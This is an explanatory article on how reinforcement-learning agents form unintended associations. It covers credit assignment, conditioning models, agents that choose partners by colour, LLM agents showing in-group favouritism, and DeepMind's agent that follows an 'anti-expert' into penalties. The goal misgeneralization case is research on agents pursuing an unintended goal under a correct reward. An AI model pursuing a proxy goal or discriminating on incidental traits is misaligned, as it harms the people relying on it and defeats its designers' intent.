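# Unintended associations that emerge in multi-agent reinforcement learning

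## How learning from reward ties behaviour to incidental features

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things are going. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions, and today it is usually a neural network. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents train in a shared environment, such as players in a card game, robots in a warehouse or shops that set prices against each other. Each agent's co-players are the other agents in the environment, whether they are learning too or follow fixed rules.

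A reward is a number that doesn't show which of the agent's observations or actions produced it. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment. Learning algorithms handle it statistically, by making behaviour depend more on whatever accompanied reward. This often identifies the real cause, but not always. Suppose a simulated warehouse rewards a robot for bringing parcels to whichever loading bay is open, and during training the open bay always has a yellow door. The yellow paint is an incidental feature, something the robot can observe that accompanied reward but does not cause it under the rules of the task. If the robot learns to steer by the paint, it has formed an unintended association, meaning that its behaviour depends on an incidental feature in a way its designers neither specified nor wanted. Nobody will notice while the yellow door still marks the open bay, because the robot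 will keep delivering parcels to the right place.

Accidental associations are more likely when several agents share an environment, because the agents observe one another. For example, a co-player's colour may correlate with how helpful it is. The agents' own habits may also create correlations that were not in the environment to begin with.

### Markov games and partial views

The standard model of several agents acting together is the Markov game. At each step the environment is in some state $s$ and every agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$. The state and the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ determine the probability $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ of each possible next state $s'$, and every agent receives its own reward $r_i$. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, a note from the University of Edinburgh research group UoE Agents, traces the model to the "stochastic games"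 that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Game theorists still use that name.

An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, $R_i = \sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. For a lone agent, "maximise the return" is a complete statement of the problem. In a Markov game it isn't, as UoE Agents point out, because the return of one policy usually depends on the policies of everyone else. A proper statement has to mention them:

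$$\pi_i \in \arg\max_{\pi_i'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R_i \mid \pi_i', \pi_{-i}\right] \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents other than $i$. Policies that satisfy this for every agent at once form a Nash equilibrium: nobody gains by changing alone. One consequence matters for everything that follows. Whether a given feature is worth responding to may have no answer until the co-players' behaviour is settled.

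Many of the cases in this field are cooperative, so the agents share one reward, and each agent has only a partial view. The model for these cases is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it with the same agents, states, actions and transitions as above, a single reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, a set of possible observations for each agent, and an observation function that gives the probability of each joint observation after the agents act. Because no agent sees $s$ itself, a local policy maps the agent's own history of actions and observations to its next action. A policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory.

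When agents see only part of their environment, indirect clues can be useful. A robot that cannot see the bay, for example, does well to turn when it sees a better-placed teammate turn. But the robot is not told which clues track the hidden state and which merely coincided with it during training, and the learning algorithm treats both alike. Shared reward adds to the problem, because when a teammate delivers the parcel, the whole team scores, and whatever the first robot happened to be doing or looking at gets some of the credit.

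### How two cues divide the credit

The simplest exact account of this comes from the study of animals. In Pavlovian conditioning an animal learns that one event, say a tone, announces another, say food. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for such learning in 1972, and it remains the baseline against which psychologists compare newer models. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, which presents a simulator for models of this family, give the rule in a form that amounts to

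$$\Delta V_x = \alpha_x \, \beta \, \Big(\lambda - \sum_i V_i\Big).$$

Here $V_x$ is the associative strength of cue $x$, or how strongly the cue predicts the outcome. The constant $\lambda$ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and is treated as zero on trials where the outcome doesn't occur. The factors $\alpha_x$ and $\beta$ reflect the salience of the cue and the outcome, and together they set the learning rate. The sum, which runs over all cues present on the trial, was the rule's innovation. Earlier rules compared the outcome with each cue's prediction separately, so two cues presented together would both have reached full strength. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the cues share one error, and their strengths stop changing once their combined prediction is correct.

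In the warehouse example, suppose two cues always appear together when reward comes. The causal cue, the raised shutter of the open bay, is hard to see and has a learning rate of 0.1 (with $\beta$ included). The incidental cue, the yellow paint, is conspicuous and has a learning rate of 0.3. The reward is worth 1 and both strengths start at zero. On the first trial the error is 1, so the shutter gains 0.1 and the paint 0.3. This reduces the error to 0.6, so on the second trial they gain 0.06 and 0.18. Each trial removes 40 per cent of the remaining error and splits the gain one to three, so the strengths settle at 0.25 for the shutter and 0.75 for the paint.

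The causal cue ends up with a quarter of the credit although it alone produces the reward. The robot's results would not reveal this, because every pair of strengths that adds up to 1 predicts the reward perfectly on these trials. Which pair the learner settles on depends only on the learning rates and the starting strengths. The order in which the learner meets the cues matters for the same reason. If an animal has already learned that a tone predicts a puff of air, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the animal learns little or nothing about the light. Psychologists call this blocking. An incidental cue can block a causal one just as effectively, so a robot that meets the paint first, and learns to predict reward perfectly from it, has no error left from which to learn about the shutter.

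A trial that presents one cue without the other corrects the strengths. If the robot sees a yellow door on a closed bay and gets no reward, $\lambda$ is zero but the paint alone predicts 0.75, so the paint's strength falls by 0.3 × 0.75, to about 0.53. On the next trial with both cues, their combined prediction is too low, and both strengths rise. If the two kinds of trial alternate, the only strengths that leave no error on either are 1 for the shutter and 0 for the paint.

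| Point in training | Causal cue | Incidental cue |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 joint trial | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| After 2 joint trials | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Settled | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After 10 alternations of lone and joint trials | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| After 50 alternations | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The correction is thorough but slow. Ten joint trials bring the error below 1 per cent, but undoing the misplaced credit takes about fifty alternations because the paint regains some credit on every joint trial. If closed yellow bays are rare in training, the endpoint is the same, but the robot may never get near it.

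These numbers come from the simplest model, in which salience never changes. In two rival accounts, attention varies with experience. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that attention goes to the cues that have predicted best so far, which in this example should shift the split further towards the paint. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that attention goes to cues with uncertain consequences, so it fades from both cues as the reward becomes predictable. Fixman and colleagues note that experiments support each account in different settings. Under either account, the learner cannot tell a cause from a cue that always appears with it.

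### From conditioning to reinforcement learning

The link between this rule and the algorithms that train artificial agents is historical as well as formal. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) traces temporal-difference learning, one of the central ideas of the field, back to the Rescorla-Wagner model. The older rule treats each trial as a single event and has nothing to offer on what happens within it. Temporal-difference learning works step by step. In Q-learning, a widely used version which Amato sets out, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects it after every step:

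$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The term in brackets is again an error, the difference between what the agent predicted and what it found. What it found now combines the reward just received with the agent's own estimate of the reward still to come. If the agent computes its estimates as a weighted sum of features, each feature present gets a share of the same error, as the cues did under the older rule, so the yellow paint would gain credit here too.

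The second part of the target passes credit back to earlier events. Once the sight of a yellow door has acquired value, whatever regularly precedes it acquires value too, even if reward never follows that earlier event directly. Ivan Pavlov saw something similar in dogs. After a dog had learned to salivate at a metronome that signalled food, his assistant showed it a black square before the metronome, without any food, and within ten trials the dog salivated at the square. An agent that must take forty steps before any reward arrives needs credit to pass back in this way, but the same process can spread a single misplaced association to earlier events.

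Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from estimates of value. Consider an agent that chooses between going left and going right, and let the probability $P$ of left be a logistic function of a weighted sum of features $x_i$. After it goes left and collects a return $G$, the basic update changes each weight by

$$\Delta \theta_i = \alpha \, G \, (1 - P) \, x_i .$$

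If the agent goes right, the update uses $-P$ instead of $(1 - P)$. When an action is rewarded, the weight of every feature that was present changes to make that action more likely next time, whether or not the feature helped cause the reward. The weights of absent features ($x_i = 0$) do not change.

The split between shutter and paint can be lopsided even though the step size $\alpha$ is the same for all features. A feature's contribution to the sum is $\theta_i x_i$, so one update changes that contribution in proportion to $x_i^2$. An input with values about 1.7 times as large as another's therefore gains influence three times as fast. The scale of the inputs thus acts somewhat like salience, and designers may have set it without considering this effect.

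### Accidental reinforcement

Reward can also strengthen behaviour that has no connection to it. B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) described hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed behaviour so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting it. One turned counter-clockwise about the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum.

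Skinner explained this as a loop in which the bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, so it is more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrives. After the food stopped, one bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before the hopping died down. When Skinner brought the food back, the bird started hopping again. He then stopped the food until the hopping died down a second time. When he brought the food back again, the bird began to walk about the cage instead.

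The explanation has not held up well for pigeons. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran a similar schedule, with food every 15 seconds. Accidental reinforcement should have produced different rituals in different birds, but nearly all the birds behaved the same way from the first two sessions onward, moving along the hopper wall, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. When the experimenters put the hopper in the floor at the centre of a large chamber, the birds circled it in a way that resembled ground foraging. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the behaviour probably develops from the species' ordinary ways of looking for food, although training could modify it within limits.

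An artificial agent has no feeding instincts, and we can check the loop in its update rule. Suppose the left-right agent above always sees the same single feature, with value 1, and gets a reward of 1 whatever it does. It goes left with probability $P$, which raises the weight by $\alpha(1-P)$, and right with probability $1-P$, which lowers it by $\alpha P$. The average change is zero, but the weight can still drift because a chance run of lefts raises $P$. Once $P$ is close to 1, the agent rarely goes right and the weight hardly moves. A solitary learner can therefore fall into a ritual by chance, though the average update favours neither action. Subtracting the average reward from $G$, a standard refinement, removes even the drift, since the difference is always zero.

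### What a second learner adds

*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, unlike in the single-agent case, each agent influences the other agents' learning as well as the environment.

Suppose two agents each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice, and both receive a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Before each round, both see a light that is randomly red or green and has no effect on the rewards. At first, both agents choose at random and match half the time. If the first agent then happens to start choosing left 55 per cent of the time under a red light, the second agent's average reward under red becomes 0.55 for left and 0.45 for right. The second agent therefore has a reason to choose left more often when the light is red, and as it does so, the first agent gains the same reason.

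If the agents go left under red with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their expected reward is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, and the first agent's advantage from choosing left over right is $2q - 1$. Each agent's incentive is therefore proportional to the other's tilt, meaning how far its probability is from 50 per cent. If the agents start at 55 and 50 per cent and both repeatedly shift their probability by a tenth of the current advantage, both are at about 65 per cent after ten shifts, and after seventeen both always go left under red. If they started with opposite tilts of equal size, the tilts would cancel out, but if one tilt were larger, both agents would end up going in its direction.

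The same thing happens separately under green, where the initial tilt may point either way. If it points right, the pair learns to go left on red and right on green. If it points left, the pair learns to go left whatever the light's colour. Both outcomes earn the full reward, and each should occur about half the time when the early tilts are independent and equally likely in either direction.

For the pair that responds to the light, the light predicts which action will be rewarded, even though it has no effect under the rules of the task. An agent that stopped responding to it would match its partner only half the time. The dependence is an arbitrary convention that earns reward only because the other agent follows it too. Game theorists would call this a correlated equilibrium, and economists call a meaningless public signal of this kind a sunspot. Further training with the same partner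 reinforces the dependence rather than correcting it, as the closed yellow bays did for the robot. However, if one of these agents is matched with a partner from another pair that learned to go right on red and left on green, the two will never choose the same action.

### Where the correlation comes from

An incidental correlation can have any of three origins, which differ in what one would have to change to make the correlation disappear.

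The correlation may come from the training environment, as with the yellow doors, or from the population of co-players, as when the helpful partners all happen to be blue. It exists even for an agent that acts at random, and the designers can remove it by repainting the doors or reshuffling the partners' colours.

The agent's own policy may also produce the correlation. For example, a robot may settle into a route on which it passes a certain fire extinguisher only after picking up a parcel. Because it always has a parcel when it sees the extinguisher on this route, its policy can come to rely on the extinguisher instead of checking the load. If the robot then starts beside the extinguisher with an empty gripper, it will drive to the bay without a parcel. The correlation exists only while the robot keeps to its usual route, a situation that researchers call policy confounding. Skinner's loop,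 if it operates, is another example, since the bird's own repetition keeps the ritual paired with the food.

The agents may also create the correlation between an incidental feature and reward by adapting to each other, as with the red and green light. If either agent kept choosing at random, as it did at first, the other would have nothing to learn from the light.

Real cases can mix these. A co-player with a fixed habit is part of the environment, but if it also learns, a small habit can grow into a convention.

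All three differ from a wrongly written reward. Suppose the warehouse's owners want parcels delivered, but the robots are rewarded for every parcel they pick up. Robots trained this way may well pick up a parcel, put it down and pick it up again. This behaviour is unintended, but it doesn't depend on an incidental feature, because picking up parcels does cause reward under the rules as written. The remedy is to rewrite the rules, whereas in the yellow-door case the rules were right and the training has to change.

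The score in a new environment usually shows which fault is present. In a new warehouse, robots trained on a badly written reward will go on collecting it, even though their behaviour isn't what their owners wanted. A robot that steers by yellow paint will do badly even by the written reward once the open bay has a door of another colour. This test can miss conventions between agents, because two agents that learned to use the light together will score perfectly in any building that has the light, as long as they stay together.

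## Agents that choose partners by colour

Experimenters can study one kind of incidental correlation directly by filling an environment with co-players whose colour correlates with how helpful they are. Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues, a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, did this in *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2025) with the boat race, an environment the group first used in 2021. They trained an agent among partners whose colour predicted their behaviour, then moved it to a community where colour did not predict behaviour. The agent kept choosing partners by colour, even after several races in which it could have seen who was cooperating.

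Economists call this statistical discrimination. Someone choosing a partner cannot see the qualities that matter, so they rely on a visible trait that went with those qualities in past experience. The standard example is an employer who must judge a candidate from a single job interview. The employer need not dislike anybody, whereas in taste-based discrimination the preference for one group is intrinsic. Reinforcement learners are not given a preference for purple, so if one develops it, it learned that preference in training.

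### What a good partner is worth

The boat race has the payoffs of a Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag or a hare. Both are needed to catch the stag, which feeds both well, while a hare is a small meal that either can catch alone. Let $R$ be the payoff to each hunter when both go for the stag, $S$ the payoff to one who goes for the stag alone, $T$ the payoff to one who takes a hare while the partner goes for the stag, and $P$ the payoff to each when both take hares. The game is a Stag Hunt if $R > T \ge P > S$. Because $R$ exceeds $T$, a player with a cooperative partner does best to cooperate, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma that player would gain by defecting. Cooperating is still risky, because a player whose partner doesn't cooperate gets $S$, the lowest payoff.

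Partner choice therefore matters a great deal. If half the possible partners cooperate and the rest defect, an agent that always cooperates for eight rounds, with $R = 3$ and $S = 0$, earns an average of 12 by choosing partners at random and 24 by choosing only cooperators.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of a cooperator in round $i$ | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| A new partner at random every round | 1/2 | 12 |
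| Keeps a cooperator, replaces a defector at random | $1 - (1/2)^i$ | about 21.0 |
| Picks at random once, watches everybody, then picks known cooperators | 1/2, then 1 | 22.5 |
| Knows the cooperators from the start | 1 | 24 |

The second row follows because the agent is still without a cooperator in round $i$ only if it has drawn $i$ defectors in a row. (The sums treat each new partner as a fresh draw and assume that the partner the agent wants is free.)

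If 75 per cent of purple players and 25 per cent of teal players cooperate, an agent that takes a new purple partner every round can expect to earn 18. An agent that keeps purple partners who cooperate and replaces those who don't with other purple players can expect about 23. Colour is useful for choosing the first partner, but after that the agent does better to go by how its partners behave. In a population where colour predicts nothing, an agent that picks a new purple partner every round again earns 12, while agents that go by behaviour still earn about 21 or 22.5.

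### The boat race

Six players, some purple and some teal, start on the bank of a river. In each episode they race across it eight times, back and forth, to reach apples that give reward. Each boat needs two rowers. Barriers block the boats at first, which gives the players time to move around and approach each other. When the barriers lift, the players pair up. Once two players are behind a boat's barrier, no third player can get in, but either of the two can leave and walk to another boat. In the boat, a player can paddle, which gives a high reward if the partner also paddles, or flail, which is safe but gives little reward. Any seated player who has not reached the other bank when time runs out misses the rest of the episode.

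Every player also wears a badge, a two-by-two pattern of dark grey and white pixels that no other player has in that episode. An agent could use the badges to recognise, before the second race, a player it saw do badly in the first. The badges change between episodes, so anything the network learns about a particular badge is useless once the episode ends, whereas it can store "purple is good" permanently in its weights. To use badges, the agent has to learn a procedure for working out, in each episode, which badge belongs to which player.

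Only one player, the focal agent, learns. Its five co-players come from a training community of bots with frozen policies. Half of the bots always paddle and half always flail. Half are purple and half are teal. The 2021 version used eleven training communities that differed only in how colour correlated with cooperation. In the 2025 version, the researchers switched off learning after a billion training steps and watched the focal agent for 600 episodes in a community where colour and rowing style were unrelated. This is a probe test, in which researchers put a trained agent in a controlled scene to find out what it responds to.

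### An index for what the agent sorts by

To score the agent, the researchers record which of four types of partner it shared a boat with: purple cooperator, purple defector, teal cooperator or teal defector. If $P_{pc}$, $P_{pd}$, $P_{tc}$ and $P_{td}$ are the proportions for one race, taken over many episodes, the discrimination index is

$$D = |P_{pc} - P_{pd}| + |P_{tc} - P_{td}| - |P_{pc} - P_{tc}| - |P_{pd} - P_{td}|.$$

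The first two terms measure how much the agent favours one behaviour within each colour, and the last two how much it favours one colour within each behaviour. A negative index means that the agent sorts mainly by colour. (The 2021 version used counts and the opposite sign, so there a positive index meant sorting by colour.)

Here are three invented agents, each observed in 100 boats.

| Agent | Purple cooperator | Purple defector | Teal cooperator | Teal defector | $D$ |
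|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts by colour | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | −0.8 |
| Sorts by behaviour | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 | +0.8 |
| Rows only with purple cooperators | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the agent that sorts by colour, the behaviour terms are both zero and the colour terms are both 0.4, which gives an index of −0.8. For the agent that sorts by behaviour, the values are swapped, which gives 0.8. An index of zero is ambiguous, because an agent that picks partners at random and one that rows only with purple cooperators would both score zero.

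The index means different things at the start and end of an episode. In the first race, an agent from a biased community can judge partners only by colour, and choosing that way is the best it can do given what it learned in training. By the eighth race, it has had seven races to see who paddles. A reward-maximising agent should therefore start with a negative index and finish with a positive one, so a negative index indicates a fault in the last race but not in the first.

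### Results with and without memory

The standard agent in the study has a long short-term memory (LSTM) module, which carries information from one time step to the next. The researchers compared it with an otherwise identical agent that had no LSTM and so could respond only to what it saw at that moment.

Agents with and without memory both correctly sorted by colour in the first race, but they were still doing so in the last. The agents without memory had the worst index and earned less reward, as expected, because an agent that can't remember a badge can't act on it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues were surprised that memory helped the other agents so little. In the 2021 experiments, too, agents with recurrent memory discriminated less, but every type of agent kept a substantial bias after training in a biased population.

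Those earlier experiments included episodes of two races and of eight, and an agent has much more to gain from tracking individual partners in the longer ones. Over two races, an agent that keeps good partners and replaces bad ones gains only 0.75 over random choice (3.75 against 3, with the payoffs above). Over eight races it gains 9. Even so, the agents with memory mostly failed to track individuals in the eight-race episodes.

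The 2025 study also measured how often the agents acted as if they were tracking individual partners. They rejoined their previous partner about a third of the time, compared with a fifth for random choice. The researchers think the difference is probably due to disqualifications, which reduced the number of available partners. They found no sign that agents preferred particular individuals. The standard agents ended up with a cooperator in fewer than half their races, most likely because the cooperators had already paired off with each other.

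A small model in the same paper shows how little an occasional reunion is worth. Let $\gamma_i$ be the chance of rowing with a cooperator in race $i$, counting from zero. Let stickiness $s$ be the chance of successfully rejoining a partner who cooperated, and awareness $\omega$ the chance of picking out a cooperator when choosing afresh. Then

$$\gamma_{i+1} = 1 - (1 - s\gamma_i)(1 - \omega)(1 - \gamma_0).$$

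With $\gamma_0 = 1/2$, random choice is the case $s = \omega = 0$, keeping a good partner is $s = 1$ with $\omega = 0$, and knowing everybody after one race is $\omega = 1$. If $s = 1/3$ and $\omega = 0$, $\gamma$ rises from 50 per cent and levels off at 60 per cent, and the expected total over eight races is about 14, not far above the 12 for random choice. Stickiness has a strong effect only when it is close to 1. Even then it has a drawback, since an agent that chose its first partner by colour and keeps that partner never samples the other colour.

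### Why the agents did not use what they could have seen

Agents trained where colour and behaviour matched perfectly had an index close to the theoretical optimum when tested, so the agents could get into the boat they wanted once they had a partner preference. The difficulty was learning the right preference.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give two reasons. One is that the best policy is hard to discover. The agent has to watch how the other boats are rowing while it rows its own, remember the badges of the good rowers, find them in the crowd before the next race and reach them in time. Each step earns little reward unless the agent also takes the others, and the reward comes a race after the observation that made it possible. Choosing a purple partner only requires seeing its colour, and it brings reward straight away in a community where purple players tend to cooperate.

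The other reason is that choosing by colour reinforces itself. An agent that prefers purple spends most of its time with purple partners and learns little about the teal players who cooperate. In the 75-to-25 community above, a random teal partner yields 0.75 on average and a purple one yields 2.25, so when the agent does try teal partners, it mostly learns to stop trying them. The researchers compare this to confirmation bias. It also resembles policy confounding, although here the correlation already existed in the population and the agent's habits only kept its reliance on colour from being corrected.

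There is some experimental evidence that discovery is difficult. The researchers trained more agents in a version where a crown appeared on any player who had paddled for at least 75 per cent of its rowing in the latest race. In the weakest condition, the crown vanished soon after the race ended. In the strongest, it stayed until players chose their next partners, so the agent had nothing to remember. The longer the crown lasted, the less the agents sorted by colour in the last race. With the strongest crown, the last-race index was positive on average at every level of training bias except a perfect correlation, where the crown added no information beyond colour. Results for the first race hardly changed, since nobody had earned a crown yet.

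The same network, with the same biased partners, learned to choose partners by behaviour once good behaviour was easy to see. The paper suggests that designers could add markers like the crowns at deployment, without fully retraining the model. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the agents that used the crowns had trained with them, and an agent that had never seen a crown would have no reason to follow one.

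### A straight line where theory predicts a step

The strength of the bias was also odd. Let $q$ be the chance that a purple partner cooperates, and $1-q$ the chance that a teal one does. An agent that has only colour to go on and picks purple with probability $p$ expects a reward of $R\,[pq + (1-p)(1-q)]$. The same formula applied to the two agents that watched the red and green light, but in this experiment the experimenters fix $q$, so it can't drift. Raising $p$ increases the expected reward whenever $q$ is above one half, so the agent should always pick purple, whether purple players cooperate 55 per cent of the time or 95. As the training bias grows from zero, the agent's reliance on colour should therefore jump to its maximum and stay there.

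The agents' bias rose roughly linearly with the community's bias in both the 2021 and the 2025 experiments, so mildly biased communities produced mildly biased agents. One simple policy that would produce this pattern is to pick purple exactly as often as purple players cooperate. At $q = 0.75$, this policy earns 1.875 per race in training, whereas always picking purple would earn 2.25.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the agents may be hedging. Each episode draws only five partners from the community, so a colour that is better on average can be worse in a given episode. If purple players cooperate 60 per cent of the time and teal players 40, for example, a group with two of each will contain more teal cooperators than purple ones in about 18 per cent of cases. This adds noise, but it doesn't explain the line by itself. An agent that can't tell when teal is the better choice still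 earns the most on average by always picking purple, and its training rewards a high average. The line may also reflect how the agents learn. Learners of this type often get a small bonus for varying their actions, and a weak advantage overcomes that bonus less completely than a strong one.

In the boat race, partly reducing the bias in the training population made agents' first choice of partner less biased. The theory predicts no improvement in that choice until the bias is gone. Whatever its cause, this graded response is useful to designers because even a partial reduction can help.

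### One learner among bots

The design isolates the learner's part in the problem, but it leaves out much of what makes multi-agent learning distinctive because the experimenters planted the correlation and the bots never change. A teal bot that cooperates keeps paddling even if no one chooses it as a partner, whereas a teal learner might stop, which would make the prejudice accurate. Group-based conventions similarly became a learning signal in their own right in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024). The small model with $s$ and $\omega$ extends the result to other repeated Stag Hunts, but it takes the agent's awareness as given and can't predict whether a learner will acquire any.

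The 2025 and 2021 papers have many authors in common, and no independent team appears to have rerun the boat race. The nearest recent work uses language models. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them share out points for ten rounds. The agents were given instructions in a prompt and did not learn from reward in the game. Afterwards, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider, and could keep some for itself.

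Under those conditions, the group name alone produced only about 2 points of favouritism. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models tested, favouritism rose by a further 3.5 to 8 points when agents had seen the groups favour their own members. Agents applied what they had seen to labelled strangers they had never dealt with, as the boat race agents did with colour in the first race. Here the link between group and generosity came from the agents' own early choices rather than from the experimenter. When Chen replaced the real history with an invented one in which the groups treated each other equally, the favouritism fell to about zero.

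Chen also offered the models a stingy member of their own group and a generous outsider. Eleven models favoured the generous outsider, and the four smallest favoured the member of their own group. The boat race agents failed to learn to favour generous individuals over their own group, but the language models had an easier task. Their prompts spelled out who had given what to whom, so they did not have to notice and remember it. The size of the effects also depended on wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, one of the smaller models, from 3.77 points to roughly zero.

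## An agent that follows its partner instead of the goal

In the boat race, agents used a partner's colour as a sign of what the partner would do. An agent can also rely on the partner's behaviour and go where the partner goes, which works until the partner is wrong. The best-known case comes from DeepMind. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) set out to build an agent that could pick up a skill by watching someone else. They wanted the agent to depend on its partner, but not regardless of whether the partner was good or bad.

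The agent moves through a simulated landscape with hills, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres, which it has to visit in a circular order. The simulator draws a new order for each episode without showing it to the agent. The agent earns a point for the first sphere it enters. After that, it earns a point for entering the next sphere in the order and loses a point for entering a wrong one. Following the order backwards earns the same reward. With $n$ spheres there are $(n-1)!$ circular orders, two of which earn full reward, so a random guess succeeds with probability $2/(n-1)!$. That is 1 in 3 for four spheres, 1 in 12 for five and 1 in 60 for six.

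For part of its training, the agent is joined by an expert bot that visits the spheres in the correct order, which the bot gets directly from the simulator. The agent earns nothing for staying near the bot, because only its own visits count, but the bot's path shows it the hidden order.

### How the agent learned to follow

Four ingredients were enough to train the agent. It has a memory, an LSTM like the one in the boat race. The expert bot drops out at random moments, which rewards memorising the route rather than only following the bot. As a side task during training, the network must predict the bot's position relative to the agent, which encourages it to keep track of the bot. The training program also varies the size and bumpiness of the terrain, the number of obstacles, the bot's speed and how often it drops out, and it widens these ranges as the agent improves.

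When Bhoopchand and colleagues removed the expert, the memory or the side task, the agent could not solve even part of the task. Without dropout, the agent learned faster but could not continue once the expert was gone.

To see what the agent was getting from the bot, the researchers compared its scores with the bot present for the whole episode ($A_{\text{full}}$), for the first half ($A_{\text{half}}$) and not at all ($A_{\text{solo}}$). With $E$ for the expert's own score, their index is

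$$CT = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}}) - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

An agent that ignores the bot scores about 0. An agent that only follows the bot matches the expert while the bot is there and earns nothing otherwise, so it scores 0.75. An agent that follows the bot and then remembers the route scores 1.

In a small flat world with four spheres, the index climbed to 0.75 after an initial period of exploration, then approached 1, and finally fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. By then the agent had learned to try out spheres, work out the order from the rewards and visit them in that order faster than the bot.

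Following emerged before the other strategies because it is much easier to discover. The agent only has to steer towards one moving object, and it receives a reward at the next sphere. Finding the order alone is as hard to learn as using badges in the boat race, because the agent has to accept some penalties, remember which moves earned rewards and use that knowledge later.

The agent that DeepMind later tested never reached the independent phase. Its training program made the worlds harder whenever it did well, which kept the index between about 0.75 and 0.85. The finished agent could not solve the task without a bot. The gradual increase in difficulty made it good at learning from an expert, but probably also kept it from learning to solve the task alone.

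### The anti-expert test

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the trained agent's expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that visits the spheres in the worst possible order and never drops out. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to the next.

The expert bot averages 20.4 points on flat terrain with four spheres and 23.5 with five, according to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the later journal version of DeepMind's work. With an expert, the agent does about as well as the expert, according to the project page for *Goal Misgeneralization*. An agent that stands still or wanders at random usually scores 0 or 1. With the anti-expert, the agent scored well below zero, far worse than a random policy.

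The follower can do so badly because of the scoring rules. Suppose the correct circle is 1-2-3-4-5 and the anti-expert repeats 1-3-5-2-4. The anti-expert never moves between neighbours, so a follower gains a point at the first sphere and loses one at every sphere after that. After 20 visits, the follower's score is −18.

The agent observes its latest reward, but the penalties don't put it off because learning is over by this stage and they no longer change the network's weights. A penalty is just another input, and the agent will react to it only if training has built in a reaction. The expert bot in training was always right, so "follow the bot" and "follow the bot unless it leads to penalties" produced the same actions and rewards, and training had no way to favour the more careful rule. Any penalties the agent did collect with the expert in view would mostly have come from straying off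 the expert's path, so they would have taught it, if anything, to follow more closely.

The original tests had already shown that the agent did little to check whether the bot was right. When a bot took the correct route for half an episode and then switched to a wrong one, the agent kept following it. When a bot showed a wrong route and then vanished, the agent kept repeating that route on its own. Bhoopchand and colleagues also found a neuron in the network that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether the sphere had added a point or taken one away. During training, they had varied the terrain, the obstacles and the bot's speed, but not whether the bot was right.

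### A wrong goal under a correct reward

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. By their definition, it occurs when a system trained with correct feedback is capable of achieving the intended goal in a new situation, but its behaviour achieves a different goal instead.

An agent can also fail in a new situation because it lacks capability. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, but it lost far fewer points than when it skilfully followed the anti-expert. The two kinds of failure also call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that improvements which normally help a system generalise may be useless or harmful if its goal is wrong. Here, better navigation would help the agent follow the anti-expert more reliably and so lose more points.

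The reward rule here was correct, unlike the one that rewarded warehouse robots for every pick-up. It penalised wrong spheres, but the training episodes left open which of several behaviours the agent would learn. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have both problems at once.

Most of the examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* are small environments that the researchers designed to produce the effect. This one came from another project, and *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a blog post by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), describes it as behaviour "that we didn't design". They did create the anti-expert that exposed it, but the agent was already prone to follow a bad partner. One case that the researchers did not set out to produce shows that the problem can arise in ordinary research, but not how often, and Shah and colleagues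 ask for systematic work on that question.

### Habit or goal?

Following a partner counts as a goal under Shah and colleagues' definition, by which a system has a goal if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well. The definition doesn't require the system to desire the outcome or the network to represent it. The following was also more flexible than the word "habit" suggests, since the agent kept up with bots of different speeds, across unfamiliar terrain, and with recordings of a human player.

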